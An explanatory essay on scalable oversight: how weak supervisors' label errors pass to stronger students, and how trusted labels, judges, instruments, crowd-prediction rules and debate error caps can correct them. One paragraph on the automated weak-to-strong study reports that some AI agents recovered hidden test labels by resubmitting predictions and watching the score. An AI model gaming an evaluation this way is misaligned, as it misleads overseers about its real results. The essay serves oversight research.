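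The two findings are compatible if supervisor errors on examples the student already gets wrong mainly stop it from improving, while errors on examples it gets right can make it worse at what it already does well. TTRV fits this pattern. Its labels were nearly always right where the model was right, so they preserved its correct answers but could rarely correct its mistakes.

### An error model that agents designed

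*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes the study mentioned earlier, in which AI agents raised PGR from 0.23 to 0.97. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning four published methods, and nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work.

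One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates the supervisor's error rates separately for each input. Here Y is 1 if the first reply is better. The method has six steps:

1. **Ask the student's base model.** Before any fine-tuning, ask the strong model which reply is better, using several prompts and both orders of the replies. The differences between the log probabilities of its two possible answers are called margins.
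2. **Turn the margins into a prior.** The prior η(x) is the model's own estimate of the chance that the first reply is better.
3. **Describe each case.** Record the supervisor's confidence, the average margin, how much the margins vary, and whether they favour the same reply as the supervisor.
4. **Fit the supervisor's error rates.** Assume that 1 − ρ₁(x) and ρ₀(x) are each a logistic function of those four features, and choose the coefficients that make the supervisor's labels most probable.
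5. **Correct the labels.** Use Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the supervisor's label, then soften the result where it is uncertain.
6. **Train and repeat.** Fine-tune the student on the corrected labels, use its predictions to re-estimate the error rates, and correct the labels again. Do this twice.

Suppose the base model gives the first reply a 20% chance of being better, but the supervisor prefers it. If the supervisor chooses the first reply 90% of the time when it is better and 30% of the time when it is worse, the corrected probability is

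(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 43%.

If the supervisor would choose the first reply equally often in both cases, the label is uninformative and the corrected probability stays at 20%.

The procedure resembles Dawid and Skene's, but with one supervisor and error rates that depend on the input. As shown earlier, labels from one such supervisor are consistent with any target. The logistic form limits how the error rates can vary, but identifying the target depends on assuming that the base model's prior is correct.

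The conclusion about the long-answer grader depends on this prior. If the base model estimates that 40% of long answers are right, the method will infer that the grader is too generous, as in World B. If the estimate is 70%, the same labels fit an error-free grader, as in World A.

More generally, suppose the fitted error rates reproduce the supervisor's approval rate η̃ for some group of cases. Before any softening, the corrected probabilities then satisfy

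η̃ · P(Y = 1 | Ỹ = 1) + (1 − η̃) · P(Y = 1 | Ỹ = 0) = η.

The supervisor's labels can affect which answers in the group get higher probabilities, but the group's average probability equals the prior. If the base model overrates long answers as much as the grader does, the correction will leave that error in place. In later rounds, the student's predictions also influence the estimates, but the student was trained on the same corrected labels.

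### What happened outside the original test

Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They report that the base model's margins were too weak to correct many labels. We would expect this result if the method's corrections come mostly from the prior, because when the prior is 50% for every pair, Bayes' rule yields the label of any supervisor who is better than chance. The researchers suspect that they queried the model too simply, allowing only a one-token answer with no reasoning beforehand.

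In its summary of the study, Anthropic calls the method tried in production the agents' most effective. According to the technical report, that method had a PGR of 0.78, so the production result does not show how the method that reached 0.97 would have performed there.

The agents' best method carried over fairly well to other tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 on checking maths and 0.47 on checking code. A second method reached 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the student's untrained predictions, which were much less accurate on code.

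Another of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps the half of the training examples whose labels best fit the student's internal representation. It favours labels that the student can predict from its own features and that similar examples share. This removes scattered mistakes but could keep systematic ones, such as approving every long wrong answer.

The agents could also submit predictions any number of times and see the PGR, which a real overseer could not calculate. Some used this to recover individual test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries, but even agents that didn't do this were using correct labels, through the PGR, to choose between methods.

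### Supervisors who are wrong where the student knows nothing

The most encouraging results come from natural errors. Burns and colleagues' main experiments and the automated study used the mistakes of real weak models, and the blog task used mistakes made by real people. In all of these, the student had learned a good deal about the task in pretraining. The strongest methods succeeded by giving more weight to what the student already knew, and they did worse where that knowledge was poor, as on code.

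The artificial errors show how students respond to particular patterns, but not how common those patterns are. Nobody knows whether human mistakes are more like the mistakes of a small model, which large students partly resisted, or like the verdicts stated in the prompt, which they copied almost completely.

None of the experiments with whole language models tested a supervisor who was systematically wrong about something the student had no independent knowledge of. The student had no such knowledge in the poem task, but that task had no supervisor. Canavan and colleagues' models could often recognise the truth, although other features were more salient.

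In two of Burns and colleagues' smaller tests, the students were linear models that had useful features but could not yet predict the labels before training. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, the student copied nearly all of the supervisor's errors. When the supervisor was AlexNet, whose errors probably matched the student's features less well, the student corrected some of them. The students started without knowledge of the labels in both tests, so the difference probably came from how easily they could express the supervisor's errors.

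A modified poem task could test the missing case in a language model. Suppose the target is still to prefer poems about the sun, but the supervisor gets every pair of long poems wrong. A student trained on correct labels could learn the rule, so PGR would be easy to calculate. But the supervisor's labels would give a student no evidence that the person's taste is the same for long poems as for short ones.

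## What extra information makes the target recoverable

A few correct labels for pairs of long poems would show whether the person's taste is the same for long poems as for short ones, but more labels from the same supervisor would not. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* (Keogh and White, 2014) describes a similar problem with food diaries. Someone who leaves out snacks one week will probably leave them out the next, so a second diary can't show how much is missing. Researchers need outside information, ideally a sample of people whose true intake they know.

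### Trusted labels on a random sample

Suppose the long-answer grader has marked 10,000 answers and approved 70% of them. An expert then checks another 200, chosen at random from the same source. The grader approved 142 of these, but the expert finds that only 82 are right.

The prediction-powered estimate adds the average correction on the trusted sample to the supervisor's average label:

estimate = (1/N) Σ Ỹᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Yⱼ − Ỹⱼ).

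The first sum covers the N cases that only the supervisor has labelled, and the second covers the n trusted cases. Here the estimate is 70% + (82 − 142)/200 = 70% − 30% = 40%, which is the true share in World B.

The trainer doesn't have to know that length misleads the grader, or anything else about the errors. *Prediction-powered inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proves that the method gives valid confidence intervals whatever system makes the predictions, as long as both sets of cases are random samples from the same population. Showing that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 human labels with the method and 449 without it. Showing that the Amazon had lost forest took 21 field measurements instead of 35. In every example in the paper, which drew on several scientific datasets, an analysis that treated the predictions as correct gave an interval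 that missed the true value.

The method assumes that the trusted labels are right on average. If the expert also passes a fifth of the wrong answers, the estimate will settle at 52% no matter how many answers the expert checks.

It also corrects an average, whereas a student needs correct labels for particular inputs. The 200 checks show that the grader passes about half of all wrong long answers, but not which ones. A trainer could look for patterns in the 60 errors, but would probably miss any pattern that accounts for only two or three.

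### How many correct labels a judge can save

In the example, the grader's 10,000 labels add surprisingly little. The expert's 200 labels alone give an estimate with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, and the prediction-powered estimate has one of 3.3. A weighted version does better:

estimate = expert's average + λ · (grader's average on the other cases − grader's average on the trusted sample).

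Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. The best value here is about 0.56, which lowers the standard error to 2.9 points. The expert alone would have to check about 280 answers to match that, so the grader's 10,000 labels help about as much as 80 more labels from the expert.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method based only on these two sets of verdicts can do better than the weighted version. Even with unlimited labels from the judge, each correct label is worth at most

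1/(1 − r²)

correct labels used alone, where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. They then prove that r² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the evaluated model's answers are (and at least half the time). A judge can therefore save at most half the correct labels.

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge's verdicts on all its answers are also 90% correct. Even if the judge rejects every wrong answer, its 10% error rate means that it also rejects an equal number of right ones, so a rejected answer is as likely to be right as wrong. In this case r² is 0.44, and each correct label used with the judge's verdicts is worth 1.8 correct labels used alone. A judge that approves everything is also right 90% of the time, but its verdicts add no information.

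Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving multiplier for several judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and for GPT-4 as a judge on MT-Bench. The multiplier stayed below two, often well below, except when the leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting a judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the multiplier somewhat, but it still stayed below two when the judge was weaker than the model it judged.

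The bound is looser when checking an answer is easier than producing it. If a judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the bound rises from two to eight. The theorem also applies to human graders, because it doesn't depend on what produces the verdicts.

Using the judge without any correct labels can give badly wrong results. Suppose the judge is a yes-or-no classifier that marks several better classifiers against its own answers, and each of them is right wherever the judge is right. Dorner and colleagues prove that the judge will rank them in exactly the wrong order, because each additional correct answer counts as a mistake.

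### Trusted labels for choosing supervisors

A trainer may also want trusted labels to decide which supervisors a student should learn from. In Worlds C and D, where the supervisors' labels were identical, the missing information was the average product of the target and the feature v, which is 1 in World C and −1 in World D. If those are the only possibilities, one correct label is enough to tell them apart, because its product with v is positive in World C (0.5 or 1.5) and negative in World D (−0.5 or −1.5).

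Li and Cai work out the cost when the labels are noisy and there are more possibilities. To tell whether a student will beat its supervisor, the number of trusted labels must grow with

(σ²/γ²) · log(1/δ),

where σ² is the noise variance, γ is the margin by which the answer is clear, and δ is the acceptable chance of error. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. Asking the question about many supervisors costs more only if their cases are different. In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 to 110 labels were enough for anywhere from 2 to 256 supervisors when the same unknown quantity settled every case. When each case depended on a separate quantity, the number rose from 175 to 749.

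Choosing weights for m supervisors is a separate problem. With n trusted labels, the expected excess risk of the student is at most

v₀² · d/n,

where v₀² limits the mean square of whatever the trainer's existing knowledge leaves unexplained in the labels. The number d measures how much about the choice remains unknown, and is never more than m − 1. With four supervisors and v₀² = 1, 300 trusted labels keep the expected excess risk at or below 0.01. No method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

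Choosing the best blend of the supervisors' labels is no harder for a large student with many features. But the trainer can only blend these labels, and an error that all the supervisors make in the same way remains in any blend whose weights add up to 1. These results also assume squared loss and a student whose predictions are linear in its training labels.

A sample of trusted labels can also miss errors on rare cases. If a supervisor always misjudges a kind of answer that makes up one in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 trusted labels has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Li and Cai show that when errors in rare regions can be very large, they can account for most of the loss from a bad choice even though the trusted sample doesn't reveal them.

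### Why easy cases don't reveal errors on hard ones

Random sampling takes a lot of expert time if some cases take a day to check. Checking only the easy cases is faster, but the supervisor's sensitivity and specificity on those cases may not hold for harder ones. Anchor points carry a similar risk, since they are usually easy cases.

Ameur and colleagues calculate the resulting error for judges of AI agents. Let s₀ and t₀ be the sensitivity and specificity measured on the checked cases, and s and t the judge's real rates for a new agent whose success rate is θ. The corrected success rate is then wrong by

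(θ·(s − s₀) + (1 − θ)·(t₀ − t)) / (s₀ + t₀ − 1).

Suppose that on short records of agents' work, a judge recognises 85% of successes and 90% of failures. Agent A succeeds 60% of the time but produces long records, on which the judge recognises only 40% of successes and still 90% of failures. The judge therefore approves 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 28% of A's work. Correcting this with the rates from short records gives an estimated success rate of (0.28 + 0.9 − 1)/0.75 = 24%. Agent B succeeds 40% of the time and produces short records, so the same correction gives the right answer, 40%. The worse agent appears better, even though the judge never saw which agent it was grading and the trainer correctly measured the judge's error rates on short records.

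In Ameur and colleagues' simulated benchmark of four agents, this kind of correction was off by as much as 24.5 percentage points and never produced the right ranking in 250 attempts. Taking the majority verdict from several runs of the same judge isn't a reliable remedy, because on records where the judge recognises fewer than half of the successes, the majority will recognise even fewer.

Measuring the error rates separately for each kind of record works if the trusted labels cover every kind, which takes a lot of labels. The researchers divided records into 48 kinds by length, type of task and use of tools. With 600 trusted labels, only 21% of the new agent's records belonged to a kind with enough labels to measure both error rates. With 4,800, the figure was 80%, and the estimated success rate was still off by 7.7 points on average.

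It was better to audit the new agent's own records at random. Checking 12% of them reduced the average error to about 2 points. The audit doesn't have to treat every record alike, as long as the auditor knows each record's chance of selection. If φ is that chance, R is 1 for an audited record and 0 otherwise, and m is a prediction of success from the judge's verdict and the record's features, the estimate is the average over all records of

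m + (R/φ)·(Y − m).

If experts check a tenth of the short records and half of the long ones, each correction to a short record counts ten times and each correction to a long one counts twice. A bad prediction m makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as m doesn't use the record's own trusted label.

If nobody can check any of the hard cases, the trainer can only narrow the target to a range. In one of Ameur and colleagues' examples, trusted labels covered only 80% of an agent's records. Successes among the covered records made up 44.5% of all records, so the overall success rate was between 44.5% and 64.5%, depending on how many of the remaining records were successes. The true rate was 52.5%. Assuming that the judge had the same error rates on all records gave an estimate of 43.1%, which is below this range.

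### Changing the conditions of grading

A trainer can also change how the supervisor works, for instance by giving some graders three minutes per answer and others twenty. The extra time affects how well they judge but not which answers are right. Economists use a related idea, an instrumental variable, to correct for misclassification.

*Identification and Estimation of Regression Models with Misclassification* (Mahajan, 2006) considers a regression in which a binary explanatory variable is sometimes recorded incorrectly. The regression is identifiable if another variable is correlated with the true value but unrelated to the measurement error. Yingyao Hu published related results in 2008 for variables with more than two values.

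Suppose, for example, that a researcher wants to know how much correct coding advice raises the chance that a user's program runs. The researcher has only a grader's verdicts on the advice. The instrument could be which of two models wrote it. The main conditions are:

- the two models give correct advice at different rates;
- the grader's error rates on right and wrong advice are the same for both models;
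- once we know whether the advice was correct, neither the grader's verdict nor the model's identity says anything more about whether the program runs;
- correct advice does affect whether the program runs;
- the grader's two error rates sum to less than 1.

If the variables are yes-or-no, this gives six frequencies and six unknowns, as in Hui and Walter's method for two tests in two populations. Here the two tests are the grader's verdict and the program's success, and the two models supply the populations.

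The second condition is hard to meet. The economist Haider shows that it fails in routine empirical work and derives an estimator that lets error rates vary with the instrument. The third condition can also fail, for example if expert users ask harder questions and their programs run more often regardless of the advice they get. *Identification of Regression Models with a Misclassified and Endogenous Binary Regressor* (2019) explains, citing DiTraglia and García-Jimeno, that a single two-valued instrument cannot correct for both this problem and misclassification at once.

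Extra grading time has the opposite properties to Mahajan's instrument.

| | Mahajan's instrument | Extra grading time |
|---|---|---|
| Related to which answers are right | Yes | No |
| Related to the grader's errors | No | Yes |

Each new time limit gives the trainer one more approval rate but adds two unknown error rates. Suppose graders approve 70% of long answers after three minutes and 55% after twenty, and never reject a right answer. At least three accounts fit:

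| Answers that are right | Wrong answers passed after 3 minutes | Wrong answers passed after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 33% | 0% |
| 40% | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 67% | 50% |

The experiment still rules out World A, in which 70% of the answers are right, and shows that at most 55% are. To find the exact share, the trainer needs to know how much the extra time helps. If it halves the number of wrong answers that graders pass, the 15-point fall means that 30% of all answers were wrong but passed at first, so 40% are right.

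One could try more time limits and extrapolate the approval rate to unlimited time. If each increase in time halved the remaining false approvals, approval rates of 70%, 55% and 47.5% would point to a limit of 40%. But graders may never notice the errors in some answers, and the 40% would still include those answers.

More time may not even help the supervisor. In Recchia and colleagues' study, participants became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them. Access to tools raises the same questions, unless the tool supplies trusted labels, as a complete set of tests for a short program does.

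### Supervisors' predictions of one another

Standard ways of combining votes barely helped the correlated panels that Kohli tested. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes also asking supervisors to predict how others will vote, then choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that gets more votes than predicted.

The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city in the state. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg and realise that many others will get it wrong. The people who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree. The actual share of yes votes is therefore lower than the average prediction, which makes no the surprisingly popular answer, and no is correct. When the question is whether Columbia is the capital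 of South Carolina, yes gets more votes than people predict, and yes is correct.

Prelec and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with idealised voters who each receive a private clue and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Everyone knows how common each clue would be if the answer were yes and if it were no, but not which answer is correct. In the model of the Philadelphia question, 20 of every 21 voters would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and two-thirds would if it weren't. For Columbia, the shares are two-thirds and one-sixth. Before seeing any clues, voters give yes a probability of 7/12 for Philadelphia and 1/3 for Columbia. These assumptions lead to the following results.

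| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| **Average prediction of the yes vote** | **81%** | **42%** |
| **Correct answer** | **No** | **Yes** |

The votes and confidence levels are the same for both questions, so no method that uses only those can answer both correctly. Voters' predictions of the vote shares distinguish the two questions. Each voter predicts a share of yes votes between the share expected if the answer is yes and the share expected if it is no. The actual share is at one end of that range, so the correct answer always gets more votes than predicted.

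The rule also worked on real questions, making 21% fewer errors than majority voting across 490 items. The reduction was 48% on state capitals and 14% on general knowledge. In another test, art professionals guessed whether paintings were worth more than $30,000. One professional had about a 30% chance of saying yes to a $100,000 painting, but a majority said yes only about 10% of the time. Each had reasonably assumed that expensive paintings are rare, and voting counted that assumption once per person. The rule corrected for this by accepting "expensive" when about a quarter of the professionals voted for it.

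For a panel of graders, the rule needs some graders who have noticed what the others missed and who know that most will miss it. A grader who has looked up a citation and found that it doesn't exist might well predict that few others will check. If nobody looks it up, there is no informed minority for the rule to use. The judges who shared a common belief, Z, are an example. When 90% of them report Z, judges who understood the model would predict 76% on average, so the surprisingly popular answer is Z, which is right only 70% of the time.

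A misinformed minority can also make the rule choose the wrong answer. Suppose 10% of graders believe a false rumour that a correct answer is wrong, and know that few others have heard it. They predict that 10% will reject the answer, and everyone else predicts 2%. The average prediction is about 3%, but 10% actually reject it, so rejection is surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues' theorem excludes this case because it assumes that all voters interpret their evidence correctly. They claim only that the rule finds the best answer given the evidence the voters have.

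### A cap on errors in unknown places

Another approach assumes that supervisors are rarely wrong, without assuming anything about where their errors occur. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute proposed a version of this in 2025 for debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In theoretical models of debate, the debaters break a hard question into smaller ones that people can answer, and a systematic mistake in those answers can make the whole result wrong.

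Irving assumes that people wrongly answer at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Bob first chooses a rule that picks out at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ. Whenever the debate reaches one of these questions, Bob may replace the human answer with any other.

If the claim is false and only looks true because of human mistakes, Bob can use this power to correct them. If the claim is true, Alice's case for it has to hold up under any changes Bob makes. Suppose μ covers 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overwrite ten answers. If Alice's case depends on a single answer, Bob overwrites it and wins. If it depends on a majority of 21 answers, and people got all of them right, at least 11 will still support Alice. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice wins exactly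 when there is an argument that no such set of changes can defeat.

A practical version is harder to design. Bob's rule could be far too long to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking the copy whether to reject each question. Sampling questions from μ would show whether the copy rejects too many. But Bob would have to think through a great deal in advance.

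The choice of μ is a more basic problem. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, while skilled debaters steer nearly every debate towards that 1%. Measuring ε on the questions that trained debaters ask would avoid this, but people may be wrong about a much larger share of those. Bowkis and colleagues have a similar worry about automated research.

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, asked how anyone could check the value of ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known correct answers. Dai also suspected that the rule might be too strict. Suppose the human is replaced with a perfect source that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. Only a tiny fraction of all possible answers bear on that program. If Bob can choose the rule after hearing the question, he can overwrite all of them, and Alice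 may lose even though the source never errs.

Irving replied that spending more can sometimes produce better answers, such as those from teams of experts with more time. If μ is known, comparing those answers with ordinary ones gives some information about ε. This amounts to collecting trusted labels on a random sample. To be 95% sure that people err on less than 1% of questions, a trainer would need about 300 random questions on which the experts find no mistake, and would have to assume that the experts don't make the same errors themselves.

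Irving's other suggestion was to raise ε until debate stops being useful for the task, then lower it a little. This finds the largest error rate at which the method is still useful, but people's actual error rate could be higher.
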